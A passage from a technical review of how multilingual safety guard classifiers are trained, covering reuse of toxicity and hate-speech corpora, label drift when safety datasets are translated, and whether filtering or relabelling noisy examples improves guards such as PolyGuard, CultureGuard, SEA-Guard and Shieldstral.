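Perspective API, which is designed to score comments, caught 93% of the toxic Portuguese texts but less than 2% of the harmful questions in Salad-Data. A guard trained only on comments labelled in the same way would probably have a similar gap. Jain and colleagues also compared Perspective with the original Llama Guard on English text. Their scores correlated fairly well, at 0.78, but Perspective was better at detecting explicit abuse and Llama Guard was better at detecting less obvious harms.

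Training on more comments doesn't seem to close the gap. *ToxicChat* (2023) trained a model on five earlier toxicity datasets and tested it on real messages to a chatbot, where it did poorly, especially on jailbreaks. Models trained on ToxicChat's own data always did better on chatbot messages, even when the older datasets were ten times larger. Those models had the advantage of training data from the same source as the test, but guard developers want that advantage too.

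Conversely, a toxic message may not need blocking when a user sends it to a chatbot. "Your advice is garbage" might justify a moderator's attention if it were sent to another person on a forum. Sent to a chatbot, it hurts nobody and may be right, and a guard that blocks it stops the user from complaining about a wrong answer.

The test's definition of toxicity affects how to interpret PolyGuard's result in Ukrainian. Dementieva and colleagues call a text toxic if it contains obscene words, even if the message as a whole is neutral. One of their toxic examples uses an obscenity to say that Twitter is full of somebody's cats. PolyGuard would be right to let that text through under its own taxonomy, but the test would count it as a miss. The texts PolyGuard missed may therefore include swearing that its taxonomy allows as well as real abuse.

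The scores also cover only toxic texts, so they don't penalise a system for flagging too much. Aegis-Defensive caught 67.3% of the Thai tweets, more than PolyGuard did, but it also blocked many harmless English prompts in the WildGuard team's test. An operator who wants to keep out obscene or abusive language could use the training parts of these corpora to improve a guard like PolyGuard, but the same data would teach the guard to block swearing that other operators may not want blocked.

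### Different definitions of hate

Even two hate-speech corpora may follow different policies. Muhammad and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of hate speech. Some define it as speech that could harm disadvantaged groups, others as speech intended to promote hatred, and others as language that dehumanises protected groups.

AfriHate includes politics among the possible targets of hate. One of its hateful examples is a Yoruba tweet that curses everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party. Under LionGuard 2's rules, the tweet would be an insult, because political affiliation isn't one of its eight protected traits. If a developer merged two corpora with these definitions and kept the original labels, the guard would learn from contradictory labels. The different definitions also make it hard to compare how common hate speech is across languages.

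A single definition can still give different labels in different places. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. The word was one reason searching for abusive keywords in Hausa returned mostly neutral tweets. The AfriHate team therefore had annotators pick out likely hateful or abusive tweets before the main labelling. That produced more harmful examples, but it also means the dataset doesn't reflect how often people write such tweets.

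How researchers choose the texts can matter as much as how they define toxicity. Dementieva and colleagues trained XLM-R separately on each of their three Ukrainian datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Translated test | Keyword test | Human-labelled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated English comments | 70 | 77 | 67 |
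| Found by keyword | 53 | 99 | 48 |
| Labelled by people | 62 | 93 | 99 |

The classifier trained on keyword data was almost perfect on its own test but no better than guessing on tweets labelled by people. Its non-toxic examples included news and fiction, so it may have learned to tell tweets from edited prose. The data labelled by people worked much better, but translated English comments gave the most even results. A developer who finds a free corpus in the right language should therefore check how it was collected before choosing it over a translation.

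The results of keyword collection also depend on the word list. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) uses lists of 3,390 entries for English and 133 for Hindi. A search with the Hindi list would probably miss many more kinds of abuse than one with the English list.

### The datasets that LionGuard 2 dropped

Tan and colleagues tested whether public English datasets would help LionGuard 2 and dropped three of them after F1 losses of up to 30%. This is limited evidence against reusing hate-speech data, because only one of the three, HateXplain, is a hate-speech corpus, and the team doesn't say which dataset caused the largest loss. HateXplain has 25,000 comments labelled as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the team tried only those about groups relevant to Singapore. The other two, Aya Red-teaming and Aegis 2.0, are chatbot datasets.

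The LionGuard 2 team kept 924 posts from a Reddit dataset about suicide that others had collected for a different purpose. Most of the model's training texts were forum comments in their original form, yet it scored 73.7 on SORRY-Bench, an English set of harmful chatbot prompts, compared with 62.5 for Llama Guard 3. Comments can evidently form a large part of a guard's training data. However, LionGuard 2 was also trained on 2,558 WildGuardMix texts, and SORRY-Bench has no benign prompts, so the score does not measure how often the model flags harmless ones.

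### How Shieldstral combines policies

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) describes reuse on a much larger scale. Mistral released the model, a guard with 3 billion parameters, in July. Its training data includes 45.2 million text samples from open datasets on toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks, chatbot safety and response quality. The team doesn't name the datasets or say how much came from each subject, so the contribution of the toxicity datasets is unknown. The total probably counts many texts more than once, because the team paired the same text with several questions and duplicated some examples.

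Shieldstral reads an instruction, a yes-or-no question and the text to judge. The questions allowed its developers to combine datasets with different policies. They designed a separate procedure for each dataset to convert the old labels into answers. For example, "Your advice is garbage" could appear once with a question about personal insults, where the answer is yes, and again with a question about racial hatred, where the answer is no. The original label remains correct, and the developers don't have to decide whether every operator should block the comment.

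The instruction also sets how strict the guard should be. The team used strict wording for jailbreak data, moderate wording for toxicity and hate speech, and lenient wording for dialogue and response quality. This only partly removes the conflict, because the training data also includes general questions, such as whether a message is unsafe, and a rude comment presumably gets a "yes" to those too.

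To filter out mislabeled samples, the team checked the labels with a language model and removed samples whose labels did not match the model's output. This check works for any dataset, but it would also remove correctly labeled samples that the model misclassified. Such errors are most likely in the languages for which human labels are hardest to replace.

The team tested Shieldstral on harm categories designed separately from those in training. When trained only on public data, the guard reached an F1 of 61.1, with a precision of 90.8%, but it found only 46.0% of the violations. F1 rose to 84.4 when the team added 4.4 million examples based on texts that a language model had rewritten to break particular rules. On Aegis 2.0's validation set, the version trained only on public data scored slightly higher, at 88.5 against 87.1. Training on old datasets apparently prepares a guard well for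 familiar harms but not for the finer distinctions in a new policy.

The results outside English are less encouraging. On prompts from RTP-LX and PolyGuardPrompts, the finished Shieldstral guard scored 91.4 in English, 77.9 in Arabic and 55.5 in Indonesian. The PolyGuard model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.1, 85.6 and 74.5, although Indonesian isn't among its 17 training languages. The Indonesian prompts come from RTP-LX, a test of toxic language, where a guard trained on toxicity corpora should do well. PolyGuard is more than twice as large, which may explain part of the difference, and on Indonesian responses the gap was only about three points. But the result suggests that Shieldstral's millions of training samples included little toxic text in Indonesian.

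## Does the harmfulness label survive translation?

A developer who translates an English dataset and keeps its labels assumes that translation doesn't change whether a text is harmful. That is usually true, but sometimes the harmfulness changes and the original label becomes wrong, which is called label drift. Estimates of how often this happens range from under 1% to more than 7% of texts, mostly because researchers measured it in different ways. A rate of around 3% seems most plausible for languages with plenty of digital text, and the rate is probably higher for languages with less, such as Igbo.

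### How a label becomes wrong

Some translations soften a harmful request. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Bengali, Chinese and Thai rate the translations in the MultiJail test set. The rating instructions gave the example of a request to hotwire a car being translated as a request to start one. The actual Bengali translation in MultiJail is even less accurate and asks how to warm a car.

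Slang is especially easy to lose. One English prompt asks how to "roofie" someone's drink, which means to drug it secretly. The Chinese version asks how to drink someone else's drink without being noticed. In Bengali, a question about which drugs to sell to children became one about which medicine to sell them. A guard model trained on these translations with the English labels would learn to label harmless or merely odd questions as dangerous.

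The raters judged 40 of the 945 translations to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. MultiJail used human translators, so machines aren't the only source of such errors. But a bad translation doesn't always change the label. A Bengali prompt about which country to attack with nuclear weapons became one about which country to allow to build them, and a strict guard might block both. The raters scored quality and did not relabel the prompts, so the study doesn't give a rate of label drift.

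Translation can also make a harmless text offensive. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, translated about 473,000 English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. In one example, "gangly" became a Catalan word for "bastard". In another, the French version of "I love being chubby" contained a vulgar sexual word that matched nothing in the English, an error known as hallucination.

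These results are old for machine translation, but they are directly relevant to PolyGuardMix because Costa-jussà and colleagues tested NLLB-3.3B, the model that produced PolyGuardMix's translations into seven languages. They searched its output for words on toxicity lists and found added toxicity in 0% to 5% of sentences, depending on the language. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The 5% maximum is partly artificial, because they excluded languages with higher rates, judging the word lists for those languages to be faulty. They also excluded Hindi, Japanese and Thai, three of PolyGuardMix's seven NLLB languages, for technical reasons.

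The word lists were reliable in some languages and poor in others. Native speakers confirmed 897 of the 898 toxic words found in French, but only 20 of 49 in Simplified Chinese. The study also did not count insults that disappeared in translation, which would be the more common problem if translators tend to soften text.

Sometimes the translator leaves the text in English. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages with GPT-5-mini, and 1.2% of the results were still in English after passing the team's format checks. Most of these were short questions from XSTest. The original label is still correct for such a text, so this isn't really drift, but a guard model can't learn Thai from an English example marked as Thai.

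Finally, a faithful translation may need a different label because people in the target culture judge it differently. Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts that chatbots handled much less safely in one language than the chatbots' other results would predict. They gave native speakers 30 of these prompts whose translations were rated perfect, and the speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, a Bengali prompt asked for an American senator's Social Security number, which has no equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, the speakers also found that the prompt had become less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in their culture.

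This is evidence that cultural drift exists, but not of how common it is, because the team picked the 30 prompts for their unusual results. A prompt can also sound less threatening and still deserve a harmful label. Drift is clearer where local rules or taboos differ, as with jokes about the Thai king, and a better translation would not correct the label in such cases.

Some apparent drift also comes from English labels that were already wrong. When GPT-5.2 rated how harmful MultiJail's 315 English prompts looked, it placed 45 in the two most benign classes. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. If a native speaker labels the Thai version of that prompt safe, the mismatch is not a translation error.

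### What human checks found

Kumar and colleagues recruited 191 people online to check their translations. For each of the 16 target languages, they sampled 50 texts, balanced between harmful and safe and between prompts and responses. Three people rated each translation, labelled the English text as harmful or safe, and then labelled the translation. They then compared the majority label for each English text with that for its translation.

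Krippendorff's alpha between the two majority labels averaged 0.94. It was 1.0 in French, Spanish and Swedish, at least 0.91 in 12 other languages, and 0.76 in Japanese. Since roughly half of the texts were harmful, these scores imply that about 23 of the 800 majority labels (2.9%) changed, about six of them in Japanese.

Fifty texts are too few to measure drift precisely in any one language. French had no changed labels, but if the true drift rate were 5.8%, a sample of 50 would still show none about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly 6%. PolyGuardMix has about 87,000 translated rows per language, so the French part could contain anywhere from almost no drifted labels to about 5,000. For Japanese, the same reasoning gives a drift rate of roughly 5% to 24%.

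The sample is even smaller as a test of the training data, at only about 25 texts per language, because about half of it came from PolyGuardPrompts, which GPT-4o had translated more carefully.

The annotators also disagreed with each other far more than the score of 0.94 suggests. Kumar and colleagues report an average agreement between annotators of 0.46, although the figures for individual languages average about 0.41. With balanced labels, this means two people labelling the same text gave different answers 27% to 30% of the time. The majority labels for an English text and its translation could still match because the same three people labelled both, and someone who is strict about an insult in English will probably be strict about it in Polish too.

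That design makes sense for measuring drift, since it tests whether the translation changed anyone's mind. However, people who have just called the English text harmful may repeat the answer without reading the translation closely, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher than 2.9%. The team could have given the translations to people who had not seen the English, but then ordinary disagreement would have hidden a drift of 3% unless the sample was much larger.

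Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller check in *MrGuard*. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate English training prompts and also to rewrite them with local details. One volunteer per language compared 100 texts with their English originals. A text scored 0 if the safety label had changed, 1 if the label was the same but most of the meaning had changed, and 2 if both were preserved.

The same average score can come from different numbers of changed labels. The plain Chinese translations averaged 1.75, which could mean that, out of 100 texts, 25 scored 1 and no label changed, or that 12 scored 0 and one scored 1. The table gives each average and, in brackets, the most labels per 100 texts that could have changed at that average.

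| Version | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 (1) | 1.75 (12) | 1.90 (5) |
| Rewritten with local details | 1.67 (16) | 1.73 (13) | 1.91 (4) |
| Rewritten to be hard to translate | 1.32 (34) | 1.58 (21) | 1.75 (12) |

One volunteer gave the plain Arabic translations almost perfect scores. Scores fell as GPT-4o-mini had more freedom to change the text, most sharply in Arabic. Developers therefore have more reason to relabel idiomatic examples than plain translations. But each language had only one rater, so the differences between languages could reflect the raters as much as the translations.

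### What automatic checks found

Al Sahili and colleagues had Google's Gemma-3-12B label 1,213 English safety prompts and their translations into 11 languages as harmful or benign, showing it one text at a time. The translation got the same label as the English prompt 92.6% of the time, ranging from 91.2% in Persian to 94.3% in Russian. When the model labelled the English prompt harmful, it labelled the translation benign 6.7% of the time.

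Much of that 6.7% probably comes from Gemma's inconsistency as a judge. Even before translation, it agreed with the datasets' own labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. Its labels matched across languages for 99.2% of the plainly harmful requests in StrongREJECT, but for only 90.2% of the borderline questions in XSTest. On borderline prompts, a slight change in wording may change the label even if the meaning stays the same. Rewording the English prompts and labelling them again would show how often this happens without translation.

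The drop in Gemma's accuracy gives a better estimate. Suppose Gemma is equally accurate in every language and translation changes the true label of a share d of the prompts. Gemma's output would then match the original label when it is correct on a prompt whose label stayed the same or wrong on a prompt whose label changed.

match with old label = 0.887 × (1 − d) + 0.113 × d = 0.887 − 0.774 × d

On average, Gemma matched the old labels on 86.7% of the translations, which gives a d of about 2.5%. Agreement was lowest in Turkish, at 85.2%, which gives a d of 4.5%. These estimates are too high if Gemma is less accurate in Turkish than in English, and too low if drift mostly affects prompts for which Gemma's labels are already close to random. Still, 2.5% is close to the 2.9% from the human check of PolyGuardMix, which used a different method and different translators.

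When Gemma was given the English alongside each translation, it judged that at least 99.4% of translations in each of the four safety datasets preserved the intent. Without the English, it put the failure rate for the same translations above 7%. Al Sahili and colleagues point out that language models tend to be lenient judges, and they treat both figures as a way to find suspicious texts for people to review.

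All 11 of those languages have a fair amount of digital text. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested some languages with much less. They wanted to know whether chatbots open web pages for harmful requests more readily in other languages, so they had to be sure the translated requests were still harmful. Small GPT models translated 296 requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each translation with the English.

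| Language | Harmful intent preserved | Both meaning and intent fully preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 100% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 98.0% | 91.2% |
| Lao | 97.6% | 88.5% |
| Igbo | 93.6% | 74.0% |

A quarter of the Igbo translations lost some meaning or intent, but only about 19 of the 296 requests stopped being clearly harmful. The share of imperfect translations therefore greatly overstates label drift. However, Gemini may have been lenient because it saw both versions together. Judges also differed, with GPT-4.1 accepting 93.9% of the Igbo translations as adequate and GPT-4o accepting 86.5%. All the requests were harmful, so the test can't show how often a benign request becomes harmful when translated into Igbo.

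### Translating chatbot answers into English

Nawal and colleagues also tested translation in the other direction, using the chatbots' answers. GPT-4o labelled 163 answers to Igbo requests, NLLB-3.3B translated the answers into English, and GPT-4o labelled them again. 72.4% of the labels stayed the same. Of the 45 that changed, 31 went from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. The share that stayed the same was 83.1% for Swahili, 82.7% for Lao and 94.7% for Haitian Creole.

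One explanation for the Igbo result is that GPT-4o missed harmful content in Igbo that it recognised in English, so translation corrected a bad label. Another is that NLLB made harmless or garbled answers look harmful. When the team repeated the test on a smaller sample with Microsoft's translator, GPT-4o gave the two English versions of an answer the same label only 72.6% of the time. The labels should have matched more often if translation had mainly revealed harmful content that GPT-4o had missed in Igbo.

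The judge also accounts for part of the disagreement. When Gemini and GPT-4o labelled Igbo answers without translation, they agreed on 80.1%. Gemini labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o missed a lot of harm, although Gemini may be less strict.

The 72.4% figure doesn't imply a 27.6% drift rate for translated training prompts, because answers are longer than prompts, the chatbots may have written poor Igbo, and most developers translate out of English rather than into it. The result matters more to people who collect native text and translate it into English for labelling, since changing either the translator or the judge could change the label on an Igbo text.

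### What evenly spread errors do to a guard

Suppose a developer translates 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign texts and keeps the labels. Take the 6.7% from Al Sahili and colleagues at face value, so that 67 harmful texts become benign. Assume also that 20 benign texts become harmful. The training set then looks like this:

| | Harmful after translation | Benign after translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
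| Labelled harmful | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |
| Labelled benign | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Total | 953 | 1,047 | 2,000 |

Of the 2,000 labels, 87 (4.4%) are wrong. Of the 1,047 texts that are actually benign, 67 (6.4%) are labeled harmful. Of the 953 that are actually harmful, 20 (2.1%) are labeled benign.

Now take a kind of text that is truly harmful with probability p. Some texts are ambiguous, so p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the errors are spread evenly within each class, the probability q that such a text has a harmful label is:

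q = 0.979 × p + 0.064 × (1 − p) = 0.064 + 0.915 × p

An ideal learner with unlimited data would estimate q perfectly and flag a text when q is above 0.5, which happens when p is above 0.436 / 0.915, or about 0.48. With correct labels, it would flag a text when p is above 0.5. The drift therefore makes the learner slightly too strict, but only for texts that are almost evenly balanced between harmful and benign.

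More than the assumed 20 benign texts may turn harmful. Gemma's labels changed for 7.4% of all prompts but only 6.7% of those it had labeled harmful, so they must have changed for more than 7.4% of those it had labeled benign. If Gemma labeled about two-thirds of the prompts harmful, as the datasets' own labels suggest, the rate for benign prompts was about 9%. If 90 benign texts turned harmful, the threshold would be 0.51, and the guard would be slightly too lenient.

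Either way, the shift is tiny, and an operator could cancel it by adjusting the guard's threshold. Evenly spread errors also bring the two classes closer together. In the first example, the probability of a harmful label rises by 91.5 percentage points between a clearly benign and a clearly harmful text, instead of 100. To judge an ambiguous kind of text with the same certainty, the learner needs about a fifth more examples (1 / 0.915² is 1.19), which is a minor loss for a developer with tens of thousands of translated rows.

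### Why clustered errors do more damage

Translation errors cluster around particular words, since a system that mistranslates a word tends to do so in many sentences. In French, Costa-jussà and colleagues confirmed added toxicity in only about 0.2% of all sentences, but 218 of the toxic translations came from the word "queer". Their dataset uses each word of this kind in about 780 sentences on average, so if "queer" is typical, more than a quarter of its sentences became toxic. In Kinyarwanda, 374 of the toxic translations came from "queer", which is nearly half of its sentences under the same assumption.

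Suppose translation adds the same slur to all 20 benign texts in the example above, and only 10 correctly labelled harmful texts contain it. The slur makes only 1% of the 2,000 labels wrong, but 20 of the 30 texts that contain it are labelled benign. An ideal learner that used only the slur to classify a text would estimate a one-in-three chance of harm and let the text through. The same 20 errors would have almost no effect if they were spread over hundreds of different words.

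More generally, let p be the share of texts containing a certain word that are truly harmful, and let r be the share of those harmful texts that are labeled benign. If no benign texts are labeled harmful, the probability that a text with the word has a harmful label is q = (1 − r) × p. Once r exceeds one half, q stays below 0.5 even when p is 1, so the learner never flags the word. More translated data doesn't help if the translator keeps making the same mistake.

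The people most affected may be those a guard is supposed to protect. In the same study, translation added toxicity to 1.5% of sentences about sexual orientation, compared with 0.7% for gender and 0.4% for disability. If a harmless remark about a gay parent is translated with a slur and keeps its safe label, the example trains the guard to treat the slur as an ordinary way to refer to gay people.

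Losing slang in translation causes two problems. If translation turns every prompt about hotwiring a car into a Bengali prompt about warming it, the guard learns to block a harmless question. The training data also lacks the words Bengali speakers would use for hotwiring, so the guard may miss the real request. Removing the faulty rows, as some developers do, or correcting their labels would solve only the first problem.

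MultiJail suggests that the same English expression can be mistranslated in many languages. Zhang and colleagues listed the 15 cases in which chatbots handled a translated prompt much less safely than expected. The hotwiring prompt accounted for seven of them, each in a different language. Native speakers checked only some of these, so some of the seven may not be mistranslations. Across the whole dataset, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap between expected and actual safety. A dataset can evidently have good translations on average and still translate particular expressions badly.

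Average quality scores are a poor way to look for drift. Costa-jussà and colleagues found no relationship between a language's translation quality on a standard test and the amount of toxicity that translation added (correlation −0.06). A random sample of 50 texts would probably miss the problem too. If 20 of 2,000 texts contain a mistranslated slur, the sample has about a 60% chance of including none of them. A developer with a small budget for native speakers would learn more by having them read every translation of a few hundred slurs, drug names and other slang terms.

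A translated test set may hide the same errors. If one system translates both the training and the test data, the guard can learn that "warm a car" is harmful and then be marked correct for blocking it in the test. PolyGuardPrompts is less exposed to this problem because different models translated it and the training data. But two models can still mistranslate the same slang, and neither the test labels nor the training labels would reveal the mistake.

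## Does removing faulty examples improve the classifier?

Developers disagree about how strictly to clean their training data. NVIDIA's CultureGuard team back-translates its examples to check whether their labels have changed, and *SEA-Guard* discards every generated prompt whose label differs from the requested one. But one of Kumar and colleagues' guards got worse on most tests after they removed poor translations. Where cleaning has helped, the average gain is usually about one point, and the tests often can't show whether the guard became more accurate or only stricter.

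Random errors hardly change what a guard model learns, so removing them should bring only small gains. Errors that follow a pattern matter more. Ghosh and colleagues raised F1 on responses by over 20 points when they corrected the labels on refusals in Aegis 2.0. A filter's value therefore depends on which errors it catches as well as how many.

### How the back-translation filter works

Joshi and colleagues consider a changed safety label more harmful to a guard than a slightly changed meaning, so they designed a filter for the first problem:

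1. Translate the English text into the target language.
2. Translate the result back into English.
3. Have NVIDIA's English guard label both English texts.
4. Keep the row if the two labels agree, and delete it if they differ.

The guard reads only English, so the filter works even for languages it doesn't understand. Suppose the English prompt asks how to hotwire a car and the target language is Hindi. There are four possible outcomes:

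| Hindi translation | Back-translation | Guard's two labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Hotwire a car" | Harmful, harmful | Good row kept |
| Asks how to warm a car | "Warm a car" | Harmful, safe | Faulty row deleted |
| Correct | "Start a car" | Harmful, safe | Good row lost |
| Asks how to warm a car | "Hotwire a car" | Harmful, harmful | Faulty row kept |

Back-translation can miss a mistranslation if the translation system has learned the same false pairing of words in both directions. For example, the system might wrongly translate "queer" as a French slur, then translate the slur back as "queer", and the guard would label both English texts safe. Back-translation may therefore miss the repeated mistakes that do the most damage.

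The third outcome is probably common. Suppose 30 of 1,000 translated rows have drifted, and the filter catches 20 of them but also deletes 5% of the 970 good rows. About 49 of the 69 deleted rows are then good. The share of wrong labels still falls from 3% to about 1%, so filtering may be worthwhile. But the good rows it deletes won't be a random sample. A small change in wording is most likely to change the guard's label on borderline texts, which a new guard most needs to learn from.

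The filter also can't detect labels that are wrong for cultural reasons, such as those on jokes about the Thai king, because the English guard receives the same harmless joke both times.

Some developers filter before translating. *LexC-Gen* (2024), a method for generating classification data in languages with very little text, uses a small classifier to relabel each sentence it generates in a well-resourced language. It then translates, word for word, only the sentences whose new and original labels match. This filtering catches generation errors but not errors introduced by translation.

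CultureGuard's second filter looks for poor translations. A language model scores each one from 1 to 5 for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and formatting. Joshi and colleagues set a low threshold of 3.5 to avoid losing many rows. If that threshold applies to the average, a translation that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else would pass with an average of 4.2. "How do I warm a car?" is fluent, idiomatic and well formatted, so this filter might miss it too.

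### CultureGuard's gain from filtering

Adding the filters raised CultureGuard's average F1 from 83.12 to 84.17. The gain was far from even:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard prompts | 85.43 | 85.15 | −0.28 |
| CultureGuard responses | 84.57 | 85.48 | +0.91 |
| PolyGuardPrompts prompts | 79.35 | 79.25 | −0.10 |
| PolyGuardPrompts responses | 73.44 | 72.89 | −0.55 |
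| RTP-LX | 89.97 | 91.49 | +1.52 |
| MultiJail | 93.94 | 95.36 | +1.42 |
| XSafety | 62.77 | 66.97 | +4.20 |
| Aya Red-teaming | 95.52 | 96.79 | +1.27 |

The changes on the first four tests cancel out, and XSafety accounts for half of the average gain. XSafety has 2,800 queries in each language, including 200 from a test of commonsense safety, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). The F1 and recall figures in the CultureGuard paper suggest that the team counted every non-English query as harmful, although Kumar and colleagues point out that a few are innocuous. Counting them all as harmful favours a stricter guard.

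The English part of XSafety is more informative because the team counted some of its queries as benign. Filtering raised recall there from 77.3% to 80.7% but lowered precision from about 74% to 72%, so F1 rose by only 0.2 points. In the other six languages, where false alarms could not lower the score, F1 rose by an average of 4.9 points. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the guard becoming stricter. Lowering the threshold of the guard trained on unfiltered data would probably have had a similar effect.

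Even if a filter removes no faulty rows, it can make a guard stricter by lowering the proportion of safe examples in the training data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which doubling that proportion made a guard more permissive. If CultureGuard's filters deleted more safe rows than harmful ones, they would have made the guard stricter.

The results on RTP-LX are more favourable to filtering. F1 rose by 4.7 points in Arabic, 4.5 in Thai and 3.1 in Hindi, but hardly changed in English, French or Spanish. We would expect this pattern if the filters had removed bad translations in the languages that are harder to translate. However, it did not recur on the PolyGuardPrompts prompts, where Arabic and Hindi each lost about half a point and Thai gained 0.1.

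It is also unclear what Joshi and colleagues compared. They say even their plain version, without cultural rewriting, came from "a translation and filtering pipeline", but they present quality filtering as the last addition to the final version. The earlier versions may already have had some filtering, in which case the extra point measures only the effect of the additional filters. If they had none, the paper's description of them is wrong.

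### Deleting poor translations

Kumar and colleagues separately tested removing poor translations. GPT-4o had already graded translations of WildGuardMix's test items, and the team used those grades to train a cheaper classifier, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to grade the training data. The classifier agreed with GPT-4o on 82% of a validation set. It caught 73% of the translations that GPT-4o had graded as bad, but 30% of the translations it flagged had a better grade from GPT-4o. The team then retrained two guards without the low-quality rows. The guard based on Qwen2.5 got worse on most test sets, while the one based on Ministral improved.

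Kumar and colleagues suggest that poor translations helped Qwen2.5 because toxic text on the internet is also often badly written. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Ministral improved when trained without the same rows. The filter also removed clumsy translations, which usually keep the right label. Most of the deleted rows were probably labelled correctly, so there was little reason to expect a large gain.

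NVIDIA researchers, including several who worked on CultureGuard, had tried much stricter filtering on training data for a Hindi chatbot. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, they kept a translation only if it scored 5 on all five quality measures and the prompt still matched its response. This removed about half of the data. With Llama's translations, the chatbot trained on the filtered data scored 43.4% on Hindi mathematics problems and 55.5% on following instructions, compared with 44.3% and 57.1% for the one trained on all the data. On a conversation test, filtering raised scores with Llama's translations but lowered them with Google's.

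The researchers concluded that filtering saves training time and that noisy data isn't necessarily harmful. However, a wrong label may affect a guard model more than a chatbot, because the guard learns to make one decision about each text rather than to write whole answers.

### Deleting examples that are too easy

*SEA-Guard* describes a different kind of cleaning, which removes examples with correct labels. In synthetic data, safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands. A guard can learn that difference in phrasing instead of what is dangerous, so the team deleted examples whose labels a very simple classifier could predict.

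The classifier is a "bag of words": it looks at which words a text contains and ignores their order. Its weight for a word v and a label y is:

w = p(v, y) × log[p(v, y) / (p(v) × p(y))]

Here p(v, y) is the share of examples that contain the word v and have the label y, p(v) is the share that contain the word, and p(y) is the share that have the label. Suppose half of all examples are safe, and "how" appears in 10% of all examples, 90% of which are safe. Its weight for the safe label is 0.09 × log(0.09 / 0.05), or about 0.053 with natural logarithms. A word that is equally skewed toward the safe label but appears in only 0.1% of examples gets a weight of about 0.0005, so the method concentrates on common phrasing.

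In each round, the team deleted the 0.2% of examples whose labels the classifier predicted most confidently, then recalculated the weights. The procedure allows up to 100 rounds and stops earlier if the remaining labels become hard to predict from single words. It reduced the data from about a million examples per language to 870,000, which would take about 70 rounds. The guard trained on the reduced data performed about as well as one trained on the full set.

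This shows that the deleted 13% of examples added little, but it doesn't show that deleting them made the guard more accurate. The method also tends to keep mislabelled examples. If a bomb recipe is labelled safe, the word-count classifier won't confidently predict that label, so the method will keep the recipe. If 70,000 of a million labels were wrong and the method deleted none of them, their share of the remaining data would rise from 7% to 8%. Developers who use the method still need a separate check for wrong labels.

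SEA-Guard also varied the amount of data. Accuracy didn't rise steadily between 200,000 and 600,000 examples per language, but it improved substantially at a million. SEA-Guard suggests that noise may have accumulated at the intermediate sizes. If the smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones, however, all of them would have had about the same share of wrong labels. The uneven results could also be due to which examples each sample happened to include. The 200,000-example set did well on average, and SEA-Guard used the larger one mainly to cover rare and culturally specific cases.

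### Correcting labels instead of deleting rows

A developer can also correct a mislabelled example instead of removing it. Alibaba's Qwen team split its training data into halves, trained models on one half and used them to improve the labels in the other, then swapped the halves. Each model relabelled only examples it hadn't been trained on, so it couldn't repeat a wrong label it had memorised.

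On English prompts, this raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's average F1 by 0.47 points when the guard blocked controversial text and by 1.10 when it allowed it. The gains on responses were 0.50 and 0.76. The 0.47-point gain came entirely from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, while the changes on the other six test sets cancelled out. ToxicChat consists of real user messages, so the improvement may matter in practice. The team didn't report the effect in other languages.

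Splitting the data in half and checking each half with a model trained on the other works best when errors are scattered. If a translator has put the same slur into hundreds of safe examples, both halves will contain it, and each model will predict the same wrong labels for the half it checks.

Research on other kinds of datasets is somewhat more encouraging. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in several existing datasets are wrong, and reports that handling these errors automatically improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. When language models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two-thirds of the time. That accuracy is useful for choosing which rows people should review, but a developer who automatically deleted or relabelled every flagged row would lose or mislabel many good ones.

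### When guards check the data for other guards

The models used to clean the data are often also used to create or test it. NVIDIA's English guard labels the original and back-translated texts in CultureGuard's back-translation filter. That guard and PolyGuard are both part of CultureGuard's four-model jury and baselines in its final comparison. GPT-4o helped label PolyGuard's training data, labelled two of its outside test sets and supplied the grades for its translation filter.

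If the English guard wrongly labels some kind of threat as safe, it will probably give that label to both the original and the back-translation. Because the labels agree, the filter does not flag the example. A jury reduces the problem only if its members make different mistakes.

CultureGuard's own test set contains signs of this. The table compares F1 on all of its prompts with F1 on only its cultural prompts. The jury screened the rewritten cultural prompts in the other languages, but not the English originals.

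| Guard | All prompts, English | All prompts, other languages | Cultural prompts, English | Cultural prompts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5-7B) | 86.3 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 95.9 |
| CultureGuard, final version | 86.5 | 85.0 | 89.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.4 | 71.1 | 83.7 | 80.8 |

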